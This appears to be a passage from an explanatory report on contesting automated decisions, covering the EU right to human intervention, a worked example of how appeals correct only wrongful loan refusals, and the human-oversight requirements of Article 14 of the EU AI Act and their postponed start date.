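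People also have an interest in being able to contest decisions about themselves. EU data protection law gives them a right to human intervention when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Appeals can also improve accuracy, because the person affected often knows what the model left out. If a bank wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 loan applicants and 50 people appeal, 30 of them with good reason, then 60% of the applicants the reviewer sees were wrongly refused, compared with 10% of all applicants. But nobody appeals a loan they shouldn't have received, so appeals correct only wrongful refusals.

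Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and override or stop them. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act exempts military systems, and few forecasts made for a company's board would count as high-risk, so most of the strategic decisions discussed here fall outside this requirement.
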